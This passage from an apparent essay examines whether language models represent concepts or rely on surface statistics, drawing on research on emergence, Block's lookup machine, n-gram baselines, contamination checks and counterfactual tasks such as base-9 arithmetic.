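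In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits neither side of the earlier debate. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained many that differed only in their random initial parameters. On several tasks, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The probability of success rose gradually with model size, so a curve drawn from one model per size could jump or climb smoothly depending on chance. The clusters remained when the group used a continuous measure of error.

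Their MMLU experiment shows that much of a jump in scores can come from learning the answer format. They took a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. One cluster of copies scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Much of the gap therefore came from learning to answer with one of the permitted options, which takes no knowledge of law or medicine.

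In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced another jump to its cause. They studied Pythia, a family of small models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "1 … 9 1 … 8", for example, the right answer is "9". The probability of "9" stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The model's attention mechanism has parallel parts called heads, each of which selects earlier tokens to draw information from. Between the same two copies, several heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the preceding token or the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the new attention patterns on the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability.

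This jump is real, nobody programmed it, and larger models make it earlier and more reliably. But the method is copying, which depends on where tokens occurred before and would work equally well if they stood for nothing. An ability can thus appear suddenly and still fit the statistical hypothesis. A model could also gradually come to rely more on a record of the key's location, and its scores would then improve smoothly. Whether scores improve suddenly or smoothly is therefore poor evidence for either hypothesis.

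### The stricter sense of emergence

In physics and biology, "emergence" usually means that a system has a simpler description that still predicts what it does, not just that its behavior is surprising. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate this with fluids. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can predict its flow from a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure. These coarse-grained variables make the details of individual molecules unnecessary. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change.

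For a language model, the details are its parameters and activations. Suppose that researchers found a variable S inside a model that took one value when Anna's key was in the red box and another when it was in the blue one. In its simplest form, the requirement would be:

P(answer | S and all other activations) ≈ P(answer | S)

In other words, once you knew S, the other activations would hardly improve your prediction of which colour the model names.

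Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- adding parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system changes abruptly into a state that calls for a new description;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- abilities acquired on one task help with others.

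They set a higher bar for language models than for crystals or gases. Atoms follow simple rules, so complicated behaviour in a crystal needs to be explained by how the atoms are organised. A language model has absorbed complicated structure from an enormous amount of text, and its complicated behaviour may simply reflect that text. Outward behaviour is therefore not enough to establish emergence in their sense. A sudden improvement is not enough either, since an ordinary program may also start working only when its last missing part is added.

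Under this definition, two premises of the common argument conflict. To call an ability emergent, you have to know something about how the model produces it, but the next premise is that nobody does. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and note that most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it.

Othello-GPT's record of the board is one promising case, although Krakauer and colleagues were not convinced that it was compact or that the model's moves depended on it. Another is grokking, in which a network seems to memorise its training examples for a long time and then abruptly begins to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network's internal complexity typically falls during this transition. One would expect this if a general rule had replaced a long list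 of examples.

Even strict emergence does not establish that a model has a concept. The copying heads in Pythia are a fairly compact mechanism that explains a behaviour, but they carry no information about anything outside the text. A model could also have a concept without strict emergence. It might follow Anna's key using an untidy collection of states that no short description captures. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic who could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". If some of the states in Anna's case carried information about the key, and the model used them because they did, the concept hypothesis would still be true of that behaviour.

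### Havlík on irreducibility

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) agrees that steep curves don't define emergence. If companies had only ever built very large models, he says, nobody would have seen small ones fail, but the abilities would have come about in the same way. He considers them emergent because nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole network from the behaviour of its artificial neurons, or work back from an ability to what each neuron does. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible" and speaks of "creation without understanding", though he adds that the latter phrase is somewhat exaggerated.

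Havlík compares this with what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence, where the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it. Neural networks are sensitive enough to make prediction hard. Havlík cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by about 0.0000000001 can affect the result of training as much as starting again with entirely new random values.

But people can later explain an ability they couldn't predict. Bedau's own examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. You might have to run the program to discover gliders, but after that you can predict where one will be in a hundred steps without computing each cell, as long as nothing gets in its way. Similarly, nobody could have predicted when a given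 Pythia model would learn to copy, but Baherwani and colleagues still found out how it did so.

Havlík doubts that such mechanistic explanations will ever let anyone deduce a network's general abilities from its parts. He may be right about very large models. But his argument applies to everything a complex network does, including its errors and crudest rules of thumb, so it can't show which abilities involve concepts. He also describes grokking as a transition from memorisation to understanding. The sudden success on new examples shows that the network now uses something more general than a memorised list, but somebody has to examine the network to find out what.

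### Marr's three levels

The claim that nobody knows how language models work is partly true and partly false. Alon Zakai, who blogs as kripken, sorts out which part is which in a June 2026 post, using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. His illustration is a traditional chess program, and the same levels apply to a language model that completes the story about Anna:

| Level | Chess program | Language model |
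|---|---|---|
| Computational: what is the task? | Choose a move that helps to win | Predict the next token |
| Algorithmic: how does the system represent and process information? | Look up memorised positions, or calculate several moves ahead and compare the value of the pieces | Repeat the last colour, keep a record of the key's location, or do something else |
| Implementation: what carries this out? | Program code running on a processor | Arithmetic on activations and parameters, running on chips |

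Developers know the top and bottom rows for a language model because they chose them. Training fills in the middle row, and for most behaviours nobody knows what it contains. Opacity here means that people can inspect every part of the system, including each individual number, without knowing its overall method of computing.

The statistical hypothesis and the concept hypothesis differ only in the middle row. "It only multiplies numbers" and "it just predicts the next token" are compatible with both, so neither statement is evidence for one over the other.

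### Guest and colleagues against mystery

In the preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks: Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) of Radboud University criticize people who say that nobody knows how neural networks work. Mysterianism is the view that the human mind is beyond human understanding. Extending it to machines that people designed is, they write, "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that we know the structure of the networks because we built them, and that we also know their purpose and the function we ask them to approximate. Pendulums and databases also behave in ways that people can't always predict, and nobody calls them incomprehensible. The researchers suspect that companies profit from the air of mystery. A 2023 post in Communications of the ACM similarly called deep learning a "white box"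 that only looks mysterious when people try to force its results into familiar concepts.

The preprint, which Zakai quotes at length, also argues from the parts to the whole. A single artificial neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Statisticians understand logistic regression, so the preprint argues that there is no reason we should stop understanding when there are thousands of such units.

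Zakai replies that a group of units can do things a single unit can't. For example, a light with two switches might be on only when exactly one switch is up. No single unit of this kind can compute whether the light is on, whatever its parameters, but three units in two layers can. Large networks that run repeatedly on their own output can in principle carry out any computation a laptop can. So someone can know what one unit does without knowing what a billion connected units compute.

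The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. Zakai accepts that Guest and colleagues use the word legitimately, and if it means knowing the task and the arithmetic, then people do understand language models. But that knowledge doesn't let anyone predict whether a model will name the wrong box when the story mentions an irrelevant green one.

Guest and colleagues go further, writing that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". This is true in the broad sense that every language model does statistics, but it doesn't rule out a record of the key. If they mean surface statistics, they are making a claim about the algorithm, and knowing the design isn't enough to establish it. Zakai treats that claim as a perfectly valid hypothesis that nobody has shown to be true.

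His own evidence against it is suggestive at best. He gave a model a fantasy scene in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run, and asked for a one-sentence summary. The model used the name correctly, although it surely appears nowhere in the training text. Zakai suspects that the model may treat names as variables, as a mathematician treats x. But copying heads like those in Pythia can also reproduce a word that a model has never seen, so the correct name alone doesn't show that the model has worked out who did what. The theorems about what networks can compute don't settle this either, because they show that a network could contain almost any algorithm, and Zakai grants that training may find only a small part of what is possible.

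Guest and colleagues accept one unknown, the data that a model stores in compressed form. They think a neural network only stores data, as a database does. Zakai answers that compression needs a method. A chess network that valued every position by counting three points for a knight and five for a rook would compress a huge number of games into a short rule. The rule would give two positions with the same pieces the same value, even if one of them was a forced loss. You have to know how the network compresses to know where it will fail, and this is again a question about the algorithm.

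The argument "we built it, so we know it is only statistics" therefore fails for much the same reason as the argument for concepts. Our knowledge has a gap in the middle row of the table, and neither the gap itself nor our knowledge of the rows above and below it is enough to show whether concepts or only statistics belong there.

### Degrees of opacity

Opacity is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. Users of a commercial chatbot may see only its answers. Its developers can read every parameter, although *The New Associationism* (2026) observes that a description in terms of units and connections reveals relatively little about what a network does functionally. Researchers who read a model's activations with current tools may find information about the key without knowing whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that better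 tools have made this gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation subtler and larger. Researchers know most of the method behind a few behaviours, such as copying in Pythia. No one understands everything a large model does in this way, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem.

"Nobody knows how it works" is too broad to serve as a premise, because a model can be opaque when it gives medical advice and fairly transparent when it repeats a list of numbers. Ignorance about one behaviour also doesn't justify a conclusion about another, let alone about consciousness. Zakai accepts that we don't know how the models work, but considers it unsound to infer from this that they could be conscious.

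Opacity does justify investigation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithms inside trained networks, assume that these algorithms have descriptions people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this the field's guiding belief. It could be true of some abilities and false of others, and researchers can only find out by examining the networks.

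You can sometimes learn how a model works by testing its behavior, without inspecting its internals. Zakai imagines playing for money against a chess program that calculates only three moves ahead. You could discover this limit by reading the program's code, or by setting traps that take four moves to spring and seeing whether it avoids them.

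## Whether behaviour alone can justify attributing a concept

Someone who uses traps to find out how far ahead a chess program looks is making an inference to the best explanation. She accepts the explanation that accounts for the results better than any other she can think of. Doctors reason from symptoms to diseases in the same way. So do most people who attribute concepts to a language model because of what it writes:

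1. The model gives correct answers about where Anna's key is.
2. A model with an internal record of the key's location would give correct answers.
3. No other explanation accounts for the answers as well.
4. So the model probably has such a record.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Let C be the concept hypothesis, S a particular statistical explanation, such as the last-colour rule, and B the observed behaviour. Bayes' theorem then gives:

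P(C | B) / P(S | B) = [P(B | C) / P(B | S)] × [P(C) / P(S)]

In the original story, a record of the key's location and the last-colour rule both produce "blue", so the first ratio on the right is about 1. A hundred correct answers to stories like this would leave the odds unchanged. In a different set of stories, a model with a record might be right nine times in ten and a model with the rule only once in ten. One correct answer would then multiply the odds by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 would become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 per cent if C and S are the only candidates.

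Titus accepts this form of argument, but she insists that the best explanation must also fit whatever else we know about the system. She points out that, except in very simple cases, several internal structures could produce the same pattern of responses.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an extreme example of a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and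 C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He doesn't require the system to work as people do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. But some methods make a performance misleading. In one of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. His play is brilliant but gives no evidence of his own ability at chess.

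The machine also helps clarify what the concept hypothesis claims. In one conversation, Anna moves the key from the red box to the blue one. In another, she puts it in the blue box at the start. The machine outputs "blue" in both, but from two unrelated entries. It has no state, common to both cases, that represents the key being in the blue box.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict about the toaster. He argues that the table need not come from a team of writers, because a computer might generate it by transforming a working model of a human mind. He thinks anyone who credited that model with mental states should also credit the table with them. This may be right about intelligence in general, but it is hard to see how the table would contain a record of the key, since the transformation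 would have worked out every answer in advance.

Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. His counterexample, a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list, refutes that definition even if nobody could ever build it. The argument from behaviour has a weaker conclusion, that a concept probably produced this model's answers. Whether such a machine could exist matters a great deal to that conclusion.

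### Counting the possible texts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of twenty tokens is:

50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 ≈ 10^94

A training text of N tokens contains fewer than N strings of this length. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give a figure of 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so its training text could have contained at most about 4 × 10^12 of the 10^94 strings. Most of the strings are gibberish, of course. But Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, which is still far too many. The numbers for whole conversations are larger again:

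| Quantity | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Tokens in PaLM 2's training text | 4 × 10^12 |
| Grammatical English sentences of twenty words | 10^30 |
| Strings of twenty tokens | 10^94 |
| Cubic Planck lengths (an extremely small unit of volume) in the observable universe | 10^185 |
| Messages of up to about 85 words that an interrogator could type in one turn | 10^367 |
| Sensible hour-long conversations, on Block's rough assumptions | 10^1500 |

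The figures for the universe and for a single turn are McDermott's. A model cannot even store all of its training text. Gilestro calculates that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model of about 140 gigabytes, is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from. He concludes that any system people could build that passed a demanding conversational test would have to be doing something more interesting than lookup.

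That is correct for a table of whole strings, but people's questions are not a random sample of all possible strings, and many are very common. Gilestro accepts that models memorise particular test questions and rare facts. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that neural networks can learn the labels of millions of examples even when researchers assigned those labels at random, leaving no principle to discover. So a model may well have looked up any one answer, even though it cannot have looked up all of them.

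The more serious limit is that a compact rule can cover a very large number of strings. A thousand names, a thousand objects and ten colours give 90 million versions of the story about Anna (1,000 × 1,000 × 10 × 9), and the last-colour rule completes every one correctly without storing any. Eliza, a chatbot from 1966, was a real program of this kind. Its code ran to about two hundred lines and could respond to an unlimited number of remarks. As Block explains, it searched for keywords and ranked them. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" outranked "everybody", and Eliza might reply with a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of their father.

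Block suggests that a modest table plus such tricks might converse as well as most people do. McDermott replies that nobody has come close, and that anyone who did would be doing serious research in artificial intelligence. In his example, an interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the program for his name. A pure lookup table needs a separate set of entries for each possible name, whereas a program that stores the name in a labelled place needs only one set but is no longer just looking things up.

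McDermott is right that a short list of tricks isn't enough, but a language model with 70 billion parameters has room for a very long list, and training can produce rules that no programmer would think of. So we can't tell by counting strings whether the model has a record of the key or many overlapping rules about words.

### Linda and the word vectors

Titus argues that sensitivity to word statistics can go surprisingly far, and her main example is a famous problem in the psychology of judgement. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to their subjects. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist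 bank teller is a bank teller:

P(feminist and bank teller) ≤ P(bank teller)

Many researchers think that people go by how well each label fits the description, instead of working out probabilities.

In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia tested three sets of word vectors, including Word2Vec, on the Linda problem. He averaged the vectors of the words in the description, did the same for each label, and checked which label was closest to Linda. In all three sets, "feminist bank teller" was closer than "bank teller". Judgements made from the vectors also tended to neglect base rates (how common something is in general), as people's do. On factual questions, their accuracy was well above chance, and they tended to be correct on the same questions that people got right. Bhatia suggested that similar vectors might underlie human judgements of this sort.

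Titus thinks word statistics explain the result, and the arithmetic supports her. Suppose that closeness to the description is 0.6 for "feminist" and 0.1 each for "bank" and "teller". If we ignore an adjustment for the length of the vectors, the closeness of a label is the average for its words:

- "feminist": 0.6
- "feminist bank teller": (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.27
- "bank teller": (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1

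Adding "feminist" raises the average because the word tends to occur in the same sort of text as the words about Linda. No part of the calculation represents one person being both a feminist and a bank teller. Averaging also ignores word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" give the same result, as Millière and Buckner note. The statistical explanation is complete here because anyone can write out each step and check that it gives the observed answer.

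Titus extends the conclusion to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which she thinks plausibly encode the same kind of information in finer detail and with more sensitivity to context. One part of her case does apply to present models. The correlation between where words occur and what they mean is a fact about human writing, so it is available to any system that learns from text.

The demonstration that these statistics are enough does not carry over to present models, which don't average word vectors. Their attention mechanism uses word order and context, and nobody can write out the procedure by which they answer a question about Linda. For GPT-3, Titus could only suggest cues that might be enough. To summarise an article, for instance, a model might rely on how often a term occurs, the first sentences of paragraphs and phrases like "I will argue that". These cues would help, but she did not show that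 a program using only them would write summaries as good as GPT-3's. She also mentions that ChatGPT summarised part of her draft badly and got the name of her central category wrong, but that was a chatbot from early 2023.

Testing a current model on the original Linda problem would not help much. Many textbooks include the problem with its answer, so the model could easily reply correctly from memory.

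Present models are far more complex than word vectors, but that doesn't show that they have concepts either. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that even a very complex encoding of statistical patterns is still only an encoding of those patterns if the system uses it only according to them. A fairly simple state can be a representation if the system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about. The greater complexity of current models makes Titus's explanation harder to check, but doesn't make it false.

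### Which explanation is simpler?

When two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, people often choose the simpler one, and Titus thinks this favours the statistical explanation. Animal psychologists have argued about a similar preference for more than a century. In the 1890s, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan formulated the rule now called Morgan's canon, under which researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. In practice, they first try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning.

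Millière and Buckner propose a version of the canon for language models, in which researchers start by assuming that a model is a lookup machine like Block's and then test that assumption against the evidence. They think the evidence refutes it, because models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. But the number of possible strings already makes a pure lookup machine very unlikely, and refuting it does not rule out compact rules. A rule such as repeating the last colour would be a more demanding starting assumption.

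The canon can also mislead people who have too flattering a view of themselves. Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for this in 2013. As Gilestro explains, it means judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of how well people typically do, although people rely heavily on rules of thumb too. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, for example, but nobody concludes that they don't know what a bank teller is. Taking the same mistake as proof that a model has only word statistics would hold the model to a standard that most people don't meet.

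The primatologist Frans de Waal reverses the appeal to simplicity by arguing that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they have similar motives. This is persuasive for people and chimpanzees because a shared ancestor could explain both the behaviour and the motives behind it, but people and language models have no such ancestor.

Gilestro thinks the sceptic's position conflicts with Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not posit more things than necessary. If the missing ingredient that is supposed to separate real intelligence from mimicry makes no observable difference, he considers it unnecessary. Electrons and dark matter are unobservable too, but they have consequences that people can check.

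This argument does not work against the statistical hypothesis. Someone who thinks a model repeats the last colour is denying that it uses a record of the key. Such a record would affect the model's answers and activations, so her claim doesn't depend on a mysterious essence.

Titus prefers the statistical explanation for its simplicity, but only if statistics are sufficient to explain the behaviour, and people disagree about whether they are sufficient for present models. Which explanation is simpler also depends on how much behaviour it has to cover. The last-colour rule is simpler for the original story, but it needs an exception for boxes that Anna leaves empty, another for boxes she only looks into, and more for stories in which she changes her mind. A model with a record also has to identify which sentences report a move. It can then use the same record to answer questions about where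 the key is, which box is empty and where Anna will have to go to fetch the key, whereas a set of word rules might need a separate part for each question.

Even then, simplicity is only a rough guide. Training favours whatever method reduces the loss starting from the current parameters, and that may not be the method people find easiest to describe.

### Why people and animals are different

Titus responds to the objection that it is unfair to require more than behaviour from a language model when we accept behaviour as evidence that other people understand what they say. The reply is that we have much more than conversation to go on with people. We see them act in all sorts of situations, we know from our own case that thoughts can lie behind such behaviour, and their brains resemble ours, so it would be odd to suppose that only one human being had a mind.

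Animals resemble us less than other people do, but the resemblance is still useful. Titus notes that researchers often want stronger behavioural evidence for animals built very differently from us, such as octopuses. By that standard, we should require even stronger evidence for a language model, especially since most of what we see of it is text.

Titus's warning that people see minds where there are none also applies here. She cites one study in which people were more likely to attribute minds to robots that moved quickly, and other researchers who argue that wanting company makes people more likely to see human qualities in things.

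A further difference follows from Titus's point about correlation. Developers train a language model to reproduce human writing, which is full of the behaviour that we treat as a sign of understanding. We should therefore expect a successful model to show some of that behaviour even if it uses only surface statistics. In Block's terms, its performance may be an echo, like Jones's chess. New Caledonian crows can bend wire into hooks to retrieve food, but they did not learn to do it from millions of descriptions of people bending wire.

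Gilestro asks us to imagine that the same model had arrived on an extraterrestrial probe, with its behaviour and internal states unchanged but its history unknown. He suspects that many people would be readier to call it intelligent, but he accepts that a system's history is evidence about how it works. Knowing that a model learned from human text is a good reason to discount an eloquent paragraph about grief as evidence of understanding, since the model had so many to imitate, but a much weaker reason to discount a correct answer to a problem that nobody has written about.

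### When behaviour does favour a concept

Gilestro describes a bumblebee experiment in which behaviour counts against imitation. Olli Loukola and colleagues let bees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the bees had their own turn without the demonstrator, they rolled the closest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. A bee that was merely copying should have chosen the ball it had seen moving. The result doesn't prove that bees have a concept of the task, but it favours something more flexible than copying. One could expose Jones in the same way by making him play one grandmaster alone.

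So behaviour favours the concept hypothesis when a specific rival hypothesis predicts different behaviour. The correct answer must also be unlikely to appear in the model's training text. Suppose Anna has five objects in eight boxes and makes ten moves, each time moving one object to a different box. There are 35 possible moves at each step, so there are 35^10, or about 3 × 10^15, possible sequences. That is more than 700 times the number of tokens in PaLM 2's training text, so a sequence picked at random is almost certainly not in it.

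Correct answers would then rule out memory, but the model could still be using a rule about words. It could find the last sentence that mentions the key and name the box in it, which would always work in stories like these. The rule fails if Anna tips everything in the red box into the blue one, because that sentence doesn't mention the key. If the model still answers "blue", and also says correctly which box is now empty and what else is in the box with the key, a single record of where things are could explain all the answers. A defender of surface statistics would have to find a new rule for each answer, or one rule that covers them all.

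She might find such a rule. Success on these tests favours a record over the rules people have thought of so far, and how confident we should be depends on how likely it is that a good rule remains undiscovered. The behaviour also doesn't show what form the record takes. The model might update it after every move, or it might work out the key's location only when asked, by looking back over the whole story.

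## Designing tests that surface statistics would fail

Researchers can easily write a story about Anna's key in which the last-colour rule fails, but it is much harder to make sure that no other rule about words would give the right answer. They can reduce this risk in five steps. They measure how well simple statistics do on the test, check whether the model has seen the questions, change the rules of a familiar task, replace familiar words with nonsense, and set problems that nobody has solved before. A good result at a late step means little if they skipped the early ones, because the model may have memorised the answer even to a nonsense puzzle.

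### A baseline from counting words

The simplest statistical predictor is the n-gram model, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It looks only at the last n − 1 words and counts what followed them in a collection of text:

P(next word | last n − 1 words) = (times those words occur with that next word after them) / (times those words occur)

Suppose the whole collection is four sentences: "The key is in the red box. The key is in the blue box. The cup is in the blue box. The ball is in the blue bag." Ignoring capitals, the counts for "blue" are:

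| Preceding words | Times they occur | Times "blue" follows | Estimate for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| in the | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| key is in the | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The story about Anna ends with "The key is now in the". The words "now in the" never occur in the collection, so the model has no counts of what follows them. A common remedy, called backoff, drops words from the front until the remaining words do occur. That leaves "in the", and the model predicts "blue" with 75 per cent probability. This is correct, but the model would also predict "blue" if Anna had moved the key from the blue box to the red one. A tester can expose this by writing equal numbers of stories in which the key ends up in the red box and in the blue box, so that any predictor that doesn't use the story scores 50 per cent.

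*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives another example, a 3-gram model completing "London is the biggest city in". The model predicts the next word from "city in" alone, so it can't use the word "London". The textbook puts the practical limit for n-grams at four or five words, because longer sequences rarely recur even in a very large collection of text.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, got around this limit with an index that finds the longest ending of a text that also occurs in the collection, however long that ending is. Using 360 billion tokens, their method correctly predicted 47 per cent of the next tokens in human writing, against 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When at least the last fifteen tokens had a match, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time. It was good at finishing long words like "hippopotamus" and names like "Trinity College", but poor at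 facts, such as whose name should come next.

### How closely n-grams match language models

Several groups have compared n-gram predictions with the predictions of language models rather than with human text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a small model on simple children's stories and wrote 378 rules, each of which keeps, drops or ignores the identity of some of the last seven tokens. For 79 per cent of the model's predictions, the best rule gave the same most likely next token as the model. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent.

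These figures are weaker support for the statistical hypothesis than they seem, because Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction, after seeing what the model had predicted. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often match the prediction. A single backoff rule, fixed in advance, matched the children's-story model only 56.7 per cent of the time. Nguyen calls the matches descriptions rather than explanations, because his account doesn't predict which rule will apply.

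Later work suggests that n-grams describe larger models less well. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words to predict the probability that models gave it. These measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation early in training. The figure then fell, most for the largest models (12 billion parameters), but stayed at 50 per cent or more. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a correlation with 5-gram scores of 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

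This does not show that the models compute these heuristics. The right word in a story is usually fairly common and related to the topic, so the predictions of any good model will correlate with the heuristics, even if the model keeps track of the key. The unexplained variation could come from more complicated rules about words rather than from concepts.

Better statistical predictors also look less like counting. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built "tree-grams", which combine neighbouring words into larger and larger units. On children's stories, tree-grams did about as well as full-sized language models with up to about eight tokens of context, but fell behind with more. However, they learn hidden features for the combined units, and we can't tell from the design alone what those features track.

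Averages over ordinary text are also a weak baseline because most words are easy to predict. In the story about Anna, only the last word depends on where the key is. The tester therefore has to run the simple rules on the test questions themselves. Suppose the last-colour rule gets 50 of 100 stories right. If a model gets 60 right, including all of those 50, it has solved only 10 of the 50 stories in which the rule fails, and the tester should report that score.

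### Checking for the test questions in the training text

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text. The usual check is to look for long sequences of words that occur in both the test and the training text. Liu and colleagues had to check their own index this way, since it could otherwise have predicted a test document by copying it from the index. They removed texts that overlapped too much with the test documents, but they point out that it isn't obvious what should count as contamination. A shared sentence may be a leak or the kind of quotation that would also appear in normal use.

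Michaelov and colleagues could search the training text of every model they tested, and used only passages that weren't in it. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial chatbots because the companies don't release the text. Even with the text, a search for matching words will miss translations, paraphrases, and versions of the same puzzle with different names. Finding no match is therefore often weak evidence that the training text didn't contain the test item in some form.

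Writing new questions after the developers have finished training the model is safer, but the model must also have no way of looking up the answers. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) discusses *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in an invented vocabulary, which begins "This is the delcot of tondam". Players have compiled dictionaries for the game, and models with web access could find these when asked to translate from its language. Without web access, models failed completely unless they had first played the game, after which they began to work out roughly what the words meant. The translation request therefore tests whether a model can infer meanings only if the model has no web access, because otherwise it tests the ability to search.

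New questions can still be so similar to old ones that the same rules about words work for both.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

One way to move a test further from the training text is to keep a task's procedure but change its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven kinds of task. For example, they asked models to add in unusual number bases, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

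Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and one carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 plus 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 plus 6 plus 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. A model that had only learned which digits usually follow "27 + 62 =" would write 89. But 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases, and about a quarter of all pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers also give matching answers, so a tester should leave these out.

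A model might also fail because it didn't understand what "base 9" meant. To check, Wu and colleagues asked each model which number comes next after a given one. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, produced these results when told to think step by step:

| GPT-4, per cent correct | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which number comes next? | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
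| Two-digit addition, no examples | 60 | 39 | 98 | 57 | 74 |
| Two-digit addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88 | 99.9 | 87 | 89 |

The middle row shows that GPT-4's skill depended heavily on familiarity, since it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. But remembered base-10 sums alone would have given far fewer correct answers. The bottom row strengthens this point, because there are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9 and the model couldn't have copied most of the answers from sixteen examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and found that models which did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

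A drop in the score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the altered task may be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps. Success in the new conditions is easier to interpret, because it rules out a method that works only in the old ones.

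GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and worse still when the problem contained an extra sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compared two ways of changing a premise. In the simpler version, the model could calculate directly from the new premise. In the other, it first had to work out an unstated quantity from what had originally happened. GPT-4o scored 93.1 per cent on the simpler version and 68.6 per cent on the other, but the harder version needs an extra inference, so the difference doesn't show that the model relied on familiar wording.

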